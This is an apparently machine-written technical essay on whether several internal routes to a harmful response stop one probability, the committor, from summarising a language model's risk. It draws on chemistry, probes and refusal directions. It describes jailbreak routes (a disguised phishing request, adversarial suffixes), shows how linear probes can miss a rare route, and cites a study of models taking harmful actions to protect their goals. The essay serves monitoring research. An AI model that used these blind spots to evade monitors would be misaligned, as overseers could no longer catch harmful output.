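# Whether Several Routes to the Same Model Behaviour Rule Out a One-Number Summary

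## Routes, outcomes and one-number summaries

A one-number summary of a language model's behaviour is a single quantity, computed from the text so far or from the model's internal state, that represents how close the model is to a particular behaviour. Here, that behaviour is giving a harmful response. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails, and a number that rose before the failure would let a monitoring system stop the response in time. Researchers have also found that a model can reach the same harmful response through different internal states. Whether this rules out a one-number summary, as some people conclude, depends on what the number is supposed to do.

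### From a prompt to an ending

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far (the prefix). The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to quite different responses.

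A single sampled token can greatly change the outcome of a response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measures this by taking a finished response, replacing the token at each position with others to which the model assigned high probability, letting the model continue from there, and counting the resulting outcomes. A forking token is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that, with enough resampling, the mix of outcomes changes smoothly at almost every position but jumps at a few, sometimes after a single token.

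A rollout is a completion sampled from a prefix to see how it ends. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates a prefix's risk by sampling a number of rollouts from it, scoring each with a guardrail (a classifier that flags unsafe text), and averaging the scores. If the guardrail scores each rollout 0 or 1 and flags 30 out of 100, the estimate is 0.3. A prefix can get a low estimate even if the response that followed was unsafe, because the average reflects the range of responses that could have followed.

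All of this requires a rule for what counts as harmful, and researchers use different ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, mostly searched responses for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counted everything else as non-refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a trained classifier. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) applies four classifiers to the final answer alone. For a yes-or-no label, at least three of the four must classify the response as a refusal, so a tie counts as compliance.

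These rules will not always agree. A rambling answer that neither apologises nor helps anyone counts as a non-refusal under the phrase list, but a judge of actual harm might class it as safe. All three rules detect refusal, which is only a proxy for the absence of harm. A harmful ending is therefore a completed response that a stated judge or rule classes as harmful, and every other completed response is a safe ending. With a different judge, the 0.3 above may become 0.2 or 0.5 even though the model has not changed.

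### Activations, directions and probes

Rollouts treat the model as a closed box. The alternative is to look at the numbers it computes while producing its output. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer and token position it holds a long list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that each layer takes this list as input and adds to it. Part of what each layer adds is information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token can reflect the whole text before it.

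An activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a response traces a path of these points, called a trajectory. For fixed weights, the prefix determines every activation in the model, so it fully describes the model's state. The activation at one layer and one position describes only part of that state and may leave out something that affects how the response ends.

A direction in this space is a fixed list of weights, one for each entry of the activation. The projection of an activation on that direction, called a linear coordinate, is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights. For example, with three entries and the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (2, 1, −1) has the coordinate 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. The activation (0, 2.5, 7) is far from the first but also has the coordinate 2, because the coordinate keeps only the weighted sum and not the individual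 entries.

The usual way to find a refusal direction is to collect activations from prompts that a model refuses and from prompts it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the current form of the hypothesis to work from 2022. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but they caution that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal need not capture everything in the model that represents refusal.

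A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest is linear. It computes the same weighted sum of activations at every token and averages the results into one score, and a score above a threshold triggers a safeguard. Other probes first pass the activations through a small neural network. They also produce one score, but that score is not a linear coordinate, and no single direction in the model's activation space corresponds to it.

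### Two routes to one response

Suppose a user asks a model in two different ways for an email that will trick bank customers into giving up their passwords, and the model writes it both times. The first time, the user presents the email as material for a staff training course, and the model's activations resemble those for an innocent request. The second time, the user asks outright and appends a string of odd characters that an automated search has found to work. The activations then resemble those for a harmful request, but the internal signal that normally goes with a refusal is weak.

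In the first case the model's activations lack the pattern associated with harm, and in the second the pattern is present but the model still does not refuse. The email is invented, but Zhao and colleagues found signs of the first case in some persuasion prompts and of the second in some prompts with adversarial suffixes or templates. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes three such cases among successful attacks.

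A route is a class of trajectories that reach the same ending as other routes but through recognisably different intermediate states. The difference has to be recognisable because two responses with different wording almost never pass through identical activations, so without some criterion for grouping them, every response would be its own route.

Two routes run through different regions of activation space, but a single number has to put every state on one line. The disputed inference is that no one-dimensional summary can work, because it will either miss one of the routes or lump together states that differ in ways that matter.

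Work on refusal lends this some support. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier research for modelling safety behaviour with a single direction. In a version of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, they found one dominant direction governing refusal and several smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for some pairs it was close to 0 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). But both findings are about directions, which give only one kind of number, and the inference is about every kind.

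### The question in chemistry

Chemists first met this problem when looking for a reaction coordinate, a single number that measures how far a molecule has got in changing from one stable form to another. The full state of a simulated molecule includes the position of every atom, and nobody can follow a reaction in that many dimensions, so chemists look for one quantity that tracks it. Retinal, the light-sensitive molecule in the eye, changes form by twisting around one of its double bonds, and the obvious choice of coordinate is the angle of the twist. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) treats that angle as the naive coordinate, and warns that naive coordinates capture the mechanism poorly and often give highly inaccurate reaction rates.

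Molecules can also have several routes between the same two forms. *Following the Committor Flow* (2025) presents a method for finding these routes and acknowledges that having many makes the mechanism harder to describe. The method still centres on a scalar, the probability of reaching the new form before the old one, known in rare-event theory as the committor.

The translation to language models is fairly direct. The prefix corresponds to the molecule's configuration, a rollout to a simulated trajectory, and the harmful and safe endings to the two stable forms. The number of endings matters because, as *Information thermodynamics of transition paths between multiple mesostates* (2023) points out, a system with more than two end states loses the obvious choice of a single scalar. That difficulty would arise if a judge sorted responses into refusals, harmless help and harmful help, but it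 doesn't arise when the judge sorts them into harmful and safe. The analogy is loose in one respect, since a molecule can turn back halfway and take another path, while a response only gets longer until it stops.

### Four meanings of "one-dimensional summary"

The phrase covers at least four demands, and the existence of several routes does not have the same consequence for each of them.

Prediction is the least demanding requirement for a one-number summary. It requires only that some function of the state, however complicated, returns a number that predicts the ending. We need not be able to write the function down or compute it efficiently, and it need not correspond to any direction in the model. Averaging outcomes over many rollouts gives an estimate of such a number. In a simpler case, where the only possible answers are yes and no, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) subtracts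 the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" at a given moment. This difference determines the probability of each answer at that moment, so the paper calls it an "exact scalar summary" of the model's commitment.

Linear prediction also requires the number to be a linear coordinate, or a simple increasing function of one. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes the general assumption that, for a given property, there is one direction such that the projection on it rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property. Here the property is the chance of a harmful ending. The same fixed weights must work for both the disguised request for a phishing email and the one with the odd suffix. Such a direction would be very convenient, because the model has already computed the activations and the weighted sum takes almost no extra computation, whereas every rollout requires generating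 another response.

Someone who wants an explanation will ask for route identification, meaning that the number that predicts the ending should also show which route the model is on. Imagine two prefixes, each with a 0.3 chance of ending in the phishing email, one because the request is disguised and the other because of the suffix. An engineer would probably want to fix these two faults differently, but the figure 0.3 doesn't distinguish them. Chemists are familiar with this problem. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020), a study of how crystals form in a nickel-aluminium alloy, acknowledges that the committor gives no direct physical insight into the mechanism, and uses it to check whether other variables that are easier to interpret are good ones.

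For control, an operator should be able to use the number to work out what to change in the model to get a different outcome. Given a direction, the two standard methods are steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation, which removes the activations' component along it. Both change the model's activations rather than measure them, and a direction that is good for reading a behaviour may be poor for changing it, or the reverse.

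In the experiments by Joad and colleagues, refusal looks like one thing under steering but like several under geometric comparison or ablation. Their eleven directions were clearly distinct geometrically, yet steering models along any of them had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Ablating the direction for safety refusals largely suppressed refusals of that kind, but models still refused prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

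Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They built sets of one, two, three and five directions, tried both steering and ablation with each set, and looked for the size beyond which more directions brought little or no improvement. In the two small models they tested, one direction was enough for the refusals that safety training produces. That direction was not unique, since different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, such as a model declining to explain nuclear fission because it was prompted to decline everything, even five directions did not give reliable control.

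## Why the probability of a harmful ending is always a single number

Prediction is the only one of the four demands on a one-number summary that some number always meets, and that number is the committor. If a process moves at random from state to state until it reaches one of two sets of states, A or B, the committor q(s) is the probability that it reaches B before A when it starts from state s. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) traces the idea to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on how ions recombine, which van Kampen generalised in 1978. Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino (2026), in *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions*, mention its use in forecasting El Niño and in genetics, where it is the probability that a gene variant takes over a population rather than dying out.

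The definition assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so q(s) does not depend on how the process reached s. Mathematicians call a process with this property a Markov process, or a Markov chain when it moves in separate steps.

### The first-step equation

Let P(s, s′) be the probability that a process in state s moves next to state s′. Whatever happens later, the process has to take one step first. With probability P(s, s′) that step leads to s′, and from there the chance of reaching B before A is q(s′). Adding up over all possible next states gives

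q(s) = Σ P(s, s′) q(s′)

for every s outside A and B. On A itself q is 0, and on B it is 1. *Explore Stochastic Instabilities of Periodic Points by Transition Path Theory* (2016) gives the corresponding equation for a process that moves in steps through a continuous space, with an integral in place of the sum.

With a finite number of states, this gives one linear equation per unknown, and the equations have exactly one solution if the process is certain to reach A or B eventually. They are linear in the unknown values of q, whether or not q is a linear function of a model's activations. The process need not be reversible. *From high-dimensional committors to reactive insights* (2024) solves such equations for dynamics that break detailed balance, which roughly means that a film of the process would look different played backwards. Text generation is an extreme case because it never runs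 backwards.

A chain with three intermediate states is small enough to solve by hand. From Start, the process moves to Upper, to Lower or into A, each with probability 1/3. From Upper it goes to B half the time and back to Start half the time. From Lower it goes to B with probability 3/4 and to A with probability 1/4. There are two routes to B, and the equations are

q(Upper) = 1/2 + 1/2 q(Start)

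q(Lower) = 3/4

q(Start) = 1/3 q(Upper) + 1/3 q(Lower)

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives q(Start) = 1/6 + 1/6 q(Start) + 1/4, so q(Start) = 1/2 and q(Upper) = 3/4. If the step from Start to Lower led to A instead, only the route through Upper would remain, and q(Start) would be 1/5. Adding the second route raises q(Start) from 1/5 to 1/2, but q(Start) still has a single value.

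### From states to prefixes

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov chain of this kind. The state is the whole prefix, each step adds one token, and P is the model's next-token probability. With fixed weights and sampling settings, the prefix determines those probabilities, so the Markov condition holds. A length limit guarantees that every response ends, and a judge sorts the completed responses into B (harmful) and A (all the rest).

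Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define B slightly differently. Under their rule, a response that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so the process can enter B in the middle of a response. If a model writes the phishing email and then withdraws it with an apology, a judge that reads only the completed response might let it pass, but under Nazeri and colleagues' rule the response counts as harmful as soon as the email does. Both definitions give a committor, but the two committors are different.

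Each new token makes the text longer, so no prefix can occur twice in a generation and there is no need to solve the equations simultaneously. One can give each completed response the value 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, then work back towards the prompt, setting the value of each prefix to the weighted average of the values one token later. Kapoor and colleagues do this on a small tree that keeps only the most likely tokens. The full tree is far too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so in practice researchers have to estimate q, even though it has a definite value.

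For a language model, the first-step equation means that q at any prefix is the average of q after the next token. So q has no expected drift along a generation, which makes it a martingale. For example, a prefix might have q = 0.1. With probability 0.1 the next token is "Sure", which raises q to 0.82, and otherwise q falls to 0.02. The average is 0.082 + 0.018 = 0.1. A forking token can therefore make q jump a long way, provided that small falls after the other tokens balance the jump. By the end of every generation q is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 for one in ten of the generations that pass through this prefix.

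The lack of drift also limits how many generations can reach a high q. At least half of the generations that reach q = 0.5 end harmfully. So if q starts at 0.01, at most 2% of generations can ever reach 0.5, because otherwise more than 1% would end harmfully. A score that tends to rise through harmful and safe responses alike has drift, so it cannot be the committor, although it may still be useful for something else.

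### What routes add

Suppose we sort harmful generations into routes so that each belongs to exactly one. Write r₁(s) for the probability of a harmful ending by route 1 from state s, r₂(s) for route 2, and so on. Since the routes don't overlap and leave no harmful generation out, the law of total probability gives

q(s) = r₁(s) + r₂(s) + … + rₙ(s)

A tenth route would add a tenth term to this sum, but the sum would still be one number.

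In the small chain, let the route be the last state before B. The same first-step reasoning, applied to each route separately, gives these values:

| State | B by way of Upper | B by way of Lower | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Upper | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Lower | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The entry of 0.15 is there because a process in Upper can return to Start and then reach B through Lower.

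*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) has a version of this sum with measured numbers.

In that study, a model first picks an option and then acts. The action is harmful with probability 0.981 if the model picked the harmful option and 0.034 if it picked the other. The overall probability of a harmful action is the sum of these two numbers, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding pick.

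Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner (2022), in *Augmented Transition Path Theory for Sequences of Events*, work out the general case for chemistry, where competing routes often overlap and a molecule's route cannot be identified from its present configuration. They give each state a label recording events in the trajectory's past and future. For a reaction that may pass through an intermediate form C, the label changes when the trajectory first arrives in C and again when it leaves C for the last time. Each labelled state has its own committor. Averaging these over the labels, weighted by how likely each label is in that state, gives the ordinary committor, provided that each trajectory has exactly one labelling and the labels do not affect which trajectories count as reactions. Routes in a language model need similar care. If some harmful responses fall under both "disguised request" and "odd suffix",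 adding up the routes counts those responses twice, and the simplest remedy is to make "both" a separate route.

Adding up all the routes loses information about how they differ, as the last two rows of the table show. Upper and Lower have the same committor, 0.75, so they lie on the same level set and cannot be told apart by that number alone. Yet a process in Lower can reach B only directly, while one in Upper may return to Start first.

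Real molecules behave the same way. In *Committors without Descriptors*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a sodium ion and a chloride ion separating in water. One water molecule bridged the ions at the critical moment in about 50% of the successful trajectories, and two did in about 40%. A single committor covers all of these trajectories, and Kang and colleagues list as one of its strengths that it stays well defined when pathways compete. *Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data* (2022) explains that seeing the mechanism as well requires a further quantity, the reactive current, which is computed from the committor and maps where the successful trajectories flow.

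### What the number depends on

A prefix has a single committor, or probability of a harmful ending, only once the judge, the sampling settings, the length limit and what happens after the reply are fixed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that all their probabilities are conditional on the versions of the judge models they used.

Temperature is the sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the software draws a token. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful ones at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Changing the temperature changes P and hence q, although four is a small count and finding none in a sample doesn't show that q is zero. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so each prefix has only one continuation and its q is either 0 or 1.

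The length limit can matter just as much. Kapoor and colleagues ran their attack-search experiments on continuations of only eight tokens, which would barely begin the phishing email. If harm is treated as permanent, a longer limit can only raise q. If a judge reads the completed response instead, a longer limit can also lower q, because the model may write the email and then have room to withdraw it.

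Later user turns are harder to handle because the model does not generate them. One option is to end the process with the model's first reply. The other is to assign a probability to each thing the user might write next. In that case q depends on the user, and is higher for a persistent attacker than for someone who says thank you and leaves. Kapoor and colleagues also define a measure for attackers who try many prompts, which is the highest probability of harm among the prompts tried so far. This is also a single number, but the averaging rule does not apply to it because it is a maximum over prompts that an attacker chose.

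### More endings need more numbers

The number of probabilities needed to describe what follows a prefix depends on how many endings are possible, not on how many routes lead to them. Suppose a judge sorts responses into refusals, harmless help and harmful help, and that from some prefix their probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. These add up to 1, so any two determine the third. With K possible endings, the full description takes K − 1 committors.

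*Information thermodynamics of transition paths between multiple mesostates* derives this count for molecules with several stable forms. It also compares two endings at a time using the pairwise committor, which is the probability of one ending divided by the combined probability of the two. For harmful help against refusal, that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. Someone who cares only about harm can instead merge the refusals and the harmless help into one safe ending, which leaves a single number, the 0.3 probability of harmful help.

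Evidence of several internal directions can therefore be relevant to endings as well as routes. Some of the eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed correspond to different reasons for refusing, such as a harmful request or an incomplete question. One probability can describe the resulting refusals if a judge counts them all as safe, but not if it treats them as separate endings.

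### Is the committor the ideal coordinate?

Many chemists consider the committor an ideal reaction coordinate. *Splitting probabilities as optimal controllers of rare reactive events* (2024) treats it as the formal definition of one, and Petersen and colleagues call it optimal for any rare transition between two long-lived states. Kang and colleagues write more cautiously that it is believed to be the optimal one-dimensional coordinate.

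McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016), in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, dispute that the committor is the perfect or exact reaction coordinate. Their main objection is that the modeller has to choose the states A and B in advance, and the physics does not determine that choice. A protein, for example, has several defensible definitions of "folded", each of which gives a slightly different committor. Many systems also have more than two stable states. McGibbon and colleagues want a coordinate that reveals the stable states, whereas the committor requires them to be specified first. They propose the single coordinate that predicts the future of the whole system with the smallest worst-case error, and show that it corresponds to the system's slowest process of change. They expect, but have not proved, that the two coordinates nearly agree when there are two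 stable states and both are known.

Kang and colleagues simulated calcium carbonate dissociating in water, which can end with either of two arrangements of water around the calcium ion. They specified only one as the end state, but they still found the other. This is reassuring about one imperfect choice of end state in one system, but it does not show that such choices are harmless in general.

The objection is weaker for language models, because an operator who wants to prevent phishing emails has chosen the ending deliberately. A coordinate whose end states were not chosen in advance might track something else, such as the language of the response. The proposed alternative also does not carry over directly, since it assumes a reversible process that keeps revisiting its states. But the point about boundaries applies to judges as it does to proteins, because two sensible judges give two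 committors and nothing inside the model determines which is right.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "optimal", which has several meanings in this literature, including one about information. Louwerse and Sivak (2021), in *Information Thermodynamics of the Transition-Path Ensemble*, show that the committor keeps all the information a system's state holds about whether a trajectory is reactive, meaning that it crosses from one stable form to the other. A similar argument applies to a harmful ending. If q(s), the probability of a harmful ending from state s, is 0.3, further details of s cannot improve the forecast because q already takes the whole of s into account.

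Another meaning concerns rates. According to *Nonequilibrium Optimal Reaction Coordinates for Diffusion* (2023), a model of a system at equilibrium that follows only the committor still gives exact values for how often transitions happen and how long they take on average. Away from equilibrium there are two committors, and it is not clear how to get a single optimal coordinate from them. Petersen and colleagues add a mathematical meaning by proving that, among all functions that are 0 on A and 1 on B, only the committor minimises the Dirichlet energy, which is roughly the average squared steepness of the function over the states the system visits. The minimum equals the rate at which trajectories cross from A to B. Their proof assumes reversible dynamics.

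Token generation is neither reversible nor at equilibrium, so only the meaning about information carries over without further work. That meaning is enough for prediction, because no other summary of the prefix, however many dimensions it has, forecasts the chosen ending better than q. Du, He and colleagues say in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* that the committor contains all the essential kinetic and thermodynamic information about a transition. Even if so, q may be hard to compute and may not identify a route.

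### What a probe can recover

The committor depends on the whole prefix, but a probe usually reads much less. Even the last layer's activation at the latest token, which determines the next-token probabilities, can lack information from earlier positions that the model will use later.

The probe reads a vector h, and the best forecast from h alone is E[q(s) | h], the average of q over all prefixes that produce h, weighted by how often each occurs. If two equally common prefixes produce the same h and have committors of 0.1 and 0.5, the best possible probe returns 0.3 for both and is off by 0.2 each time. If the riskier prefix becomes four times as common as the other, the best output rises to 0.42, although the model and both committors are unchanged. So the best output for a probe depends on the mix of prompts it receives, but q does not.

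Two prefixes will rarely produce the same vector, but a probe trained on limited data gives similar outputs for similar vectors, so the effect is close to that of identical vectors. More training data or a more flexible probe can bring the probe's output closer to E[q(s) | h], but recovering the rest of q requires reading more of the model's state. Whether E[q(s) | h] is a linear function of h is a separate question.

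## When one linear direction can carry that probability and when it cannot

The best forecast that a probe can make from an activation h is q(h) = E[q(s) | h]. A linear coordinate can carry this forecast only if q(h) = g(w·h), where g is a function of one variable and w·h is a weighted sum with the same weights w for every h. Statisticians call this a single-index model and g its link function. If q depends on several weighted sums, they call it a multi-index model. Wu and Maggioni (2024), in *Conditional Regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model*, trace the theory of these models to a 1982 conjecture about how quickly estimates can improve with more data.

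### The gradient criterion

The gradient of q at h is the list of slopes of q, one for each entry of the activation, and it points in the direction in which q rises fastest. On a convex region (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points), a differentiable q has the form g(w·h) exactly when its gradient is parallel to w at every point, counting a zero gradient as parallel.

If q(h) = g(w·h), the chain rule gives ∇q(h) = g′(w·h) w, which is a multiple of w. For the converse, suppose the gradient is a multiple of w everywhere, and take two activations with the same value of w·h. The line between them is perpendicular to w, and therefore to the gradient at every point along it, so q is constant along the line. All activations with the same w·h therefore have the same q.

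Two non-parallel gradients therefore rule out a single-index model on that region. Parallel gradients at every sampled point do not prove that such a model holds, because the gradient at an unsampled point might not be parallel to the rest.

The proof fails without convexity. Suppose the activations form two separate clusters, perhaps one for English prompts and one for French. Let q be σ(w·h) in the English cluster and σ(w·h − 3) in the French one, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Every gradient is parallel to w, but an activation with w·h = 1 has a q of about 0.73 in English and 0.12 in French. Predicting q also requires a coordinate that identifies the cluster.

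Real activations from a finite set of prefixes are isolated points, and q has no gradient at an isolated point. Researchers can fit a smooth function, such as a small neural network, to the points and take its gradient instead, but the result then depends partly on how the function behaves between the points.

### Counting the coordinates

When one direction is not enough, the gradients also show how many are. The outer product of a gradient with itself is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is slope i times slope j. Averaging these tables over all activations gives the matrix

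C = E[∇q ∇qᵀ]

The rank of C is the number of independent directions among the gradients, and on a convex region it is the number of linear coordinates that q needs. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) shows that each eigenvalue of C equals the average squared slope of q along the matching eigenvector. So if an eigenvalue is zero, q is flat along its eigenvector, and a probe can ignore that direction. For a single-index model, C has rank one, and any nonzero gradient gives w.

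Two fields use this matrix, sufficient dimension reduction and active subspaces. *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces* (2019) names a 1993 article by Samarov as an important early source, and distinguishes the fields by how the data are obtained. In sufficient dimension reduction, statisticians analyse data they have observed, while in active subspaces the experimenter usually chooses the inputs. A researcher studying a language model can do either, by recording activations from ordinary prompts or by writing chosen activations into the model and observing the result. C averages over different activations in the two cases, so its eigenvalues can differ even for the same model.

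In the statistical version, the aim is to find the central mean subspace, the smallest set of directions that determines the average outcome. If a harmful ending counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, the average outcome is q. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, note that this subspace exists if the inputs fill an open convex region. Otherwise it may not exist, and *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) gives the same warning for a closely related subspace. For example, if two entries of the activation are always equal and q depends on their common value, either entry alone determines q, so the direction is not unique and two researchers could correctly report different ones.

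q is much easier to learn when it depends on few coordinates. Yuan and colleagues compare convergence rates for functions known only to have a bounded slope. By those rates, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data if q depends on one known coordinate and 16 times as much if it depends on two known coordinates. If q may depend on all of 40 coordinates, the factor is 2⁴², or about four trillion.

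### Two routes, either of which is enough

Return to the phishing email. Let a measure how well the user has disguised the request and b how strongly the odd suffix weakens refusal, and suppose that both are linear coordinates of the activation. Each route succeeds with a probability that rises steeply around 0.5:

p(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(z − 0.5)))

If the routes work independently, the response is safe only when both fail, so

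q(a, b) = 1 − (1 − p(a))(1 − p(b))

At (0.5, 0), a half-strength disguise with no suffix, the gradient is about (2.48, 0.03), so the disguise matters far more than the suffix there. At (0, 0.5), the gradient is about (0.03, 2.48). These two gradients are nearly at right angles, so no single direction carries q over the whole range of a and b.

The sum a + b, the most obvious single direction, does not determine q. The points (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.3) have the same sum, but q is about 0.73 at the first and 0.22 at the second, so two weak attacks together achieve much less than one strong attack. Rescaling q, for example by taking its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), does not help either, because it multiplies each gradient by a positive number and leaves its direction unchanged.

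This failure is easy to miss if every test prompt uses either the disguise or the suffix but never both, so that a or b is always zero. These prompts lie on two lines that meet at a corner, which do not form a convex region, and on those lines q is a function of a + b. A linear probe trained on the sum would fit them almost perfectly, but it would give the mixed prompt at (0.3, 0.3) a probability of about 0.73, more than three times the true value.

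Unequal numbers of prompts cause a different problem. With half the prompts at (0.5, 0) and half at (0, 0.5), the eigenvalues of C are about 3.17 and 3.00, so both directions clearly matter. If 99% of the prompts are at (0.5, 0), the eigenvalues become 6.11 and 0.06. *A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces* (2026) explains that the leading directions still approximate a function well when the remaining eigenvalues are small, but this describes the average over prompts. If we keep only the leading direction, which is almost exactly a, the suffix prompt at (0, 0.5), with q of 0.50, is nearly indistinguishable from a harmless prompt at (0, 0), with q of 0.01. The sum a + b would distinguish them better, but the eigenvalues rank directions by average squared slope, which gives more weight to the common route.

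Constantine and colleagues similarly warn that randomly sampled gradients may miss the directions that matter if a function varies only in a small part of its domain. A rare attack that works only above a sharp threshold would produce such a function.

### Two routes on opposite sides

Now suppose there is only one relevant coordinate, x. The disguise pushes x up, the suffix pushes it down, and the model refuses reliably only near the middle:

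q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(|x| − 1)))

The probability q of a harmful ending is below 0.0001 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = ±1, and 0.99 at x = ±1.5. One linear coordinate is enough here because the formula for q depends only on x, even though q is not differentiable at zero. However, q falls and then rises as x increases, so it cannot be matched by a linear probe, whose output can only rise or only fall.

When the data are symmetric around zero, a linear probe ranks cases no better than chance. A randomly chosen harmful case has a higher x than a randomly chosen safe case exactly half the time. Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, gives x a weight of zero, because by symmetry a positive weight fits as well as the equal negative one and the best fit lies midway between them. A well-chosen threshold can still classify more than half the prompts correctly. If a quarter of the prompts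 are at −1.5, half at 0 and a quarter at 1.5, flagging everything above 1 classifies about three quarters correctly, but it misses every attack that uses the suffix.

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by taking the difference between group averages. That fails here too, because both averages are zero. Sliced inverse regression, a statistical method, has the same known weakness. It sorts examples by outcome, averages the inputs in each group and looks for directions along which the averages differ. With only two outcomes, that amounts to taking the difference between two averages. Yuan and colleagues point out that the method is not guaranteed to recover the direction for a symmetric link such as g(z) = z² with normally distributed inputs.

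With two outcomes, the method also returns at most one direction, even if q needs several. So finding a refusal direction this way is no evidence that one direction is enough.

Averaging the gradients doesn't solve the problem, because the positive slopes on the right cancel the negative slopes on the left. The matrix C avoids this by averaging products of slopes, so in this example it has one positive eigenvalue and gives the correct direction.

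Estimating C well from data is harder. Yuan and colleagues propose a smoothed version whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But their method assumes the input distribution is known, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of a language model's activations. The constant in their error bound also grows with the number of input dimensions. For a quadratic link and normally distributed inputs, going from 40 to 4,000 dimensions multiplies the constant by 10,000.

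### Two routes that need one direction, and one route that needs several

The number of routes does not settle how many directions q needs. Keep a and b as before, but suppose the model refuses unless the disguise and the suffix together are strong enough:

q(a, b) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(a + b − 0.5)))

The gradient is now 10q(1 − q) times (1, 1), which has the same direction everywhere. A user can still get the phishing email by strengthening either the disguise or the suffix, and the intermediate activations still differ recognisably between the two routes, but a + b alone determines q exactly. The points (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3) all give q = 0.73. Prompts that use only one kind of attack would barely distinguish this model from the one in which either route is enough. The mixed prompt at (0.3, 0.3) would distinguish them, because it gives q = 0.73 in this model and 0.22 in the other.

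A single route can need several linear directions if it bends. Wu and Maggioni study functions that depend only on the position of the nearest point on some curve. The gradient of such a function at any point is parallel to the curve at the nearest point on the curve, so it changes direction as the curve bends. A route that bends within a plane therefore needs two linear directions instead of the one that a straight route needs.

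Wu and Maggioni applied their method to a committor in a simulated system with 40 dimensions. Random motion carries the system along a circular path, and the end states are two low-energy regions, one towards each end of the path. From each of 40,000 starting configurations, they simulated 40,000 trajectories and recorded the fraction that reached one particular end state first. Their method groups configurations with similar fractions, estimates the local direction of the path in each group, and fits the committor along that direction. In tenfold cross-validation the mean squared error was 0.0017, or a typical error of about 0.04 in the probability. Sampling noise can explain only a tiny part of that error, because each fraction was calculated from so many trajectories.

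The experiment includes no comparison with a single linear coordinate, but no such coordinate could be exact, because the path turns through about 250 degrees between the centres of the two low-energy regions. Every linear coordinate both rises and falls along an arc longer than a half-circle, so it takes the same value at two points with different committors.

Two linear coordinates, rather than 40, should be nearly enough for the committor in this experiment, because a circle lies in a plane and two coordinates in that plane determine the position along it. But the plane can be hard to find. Wu and Maggioni report that the circular path was hard to see even in a plot of the three directions along which the configurations varied most. The directions in which activations vary most may likewise have little to do with q.

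Other curves need many more coordinates. Wu and Maggioni built a family of curves called Meyer helices for tests of the method that did not involve a committor. The number of linear dimensions needed to capture a Meyer helix grows roughly in proportion to the dimension of the surrounding space. If a route in a language model had this shape, a single number, the distance travelled along it, could still determine q, but a linear description would need dozens or even hundreds of coordinates.

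Wu and Maggioni's method assumes that points with similar values of the function lie close together on the curve. If the function rises and falls, one value can occur on several separate pieces of the curve, which they say are difficult to sort out in high dimensions. Two routes to a harmful ending would raise the same difficulty, since prefixes with a q of 0.3 could lie on either route.

### The combinations

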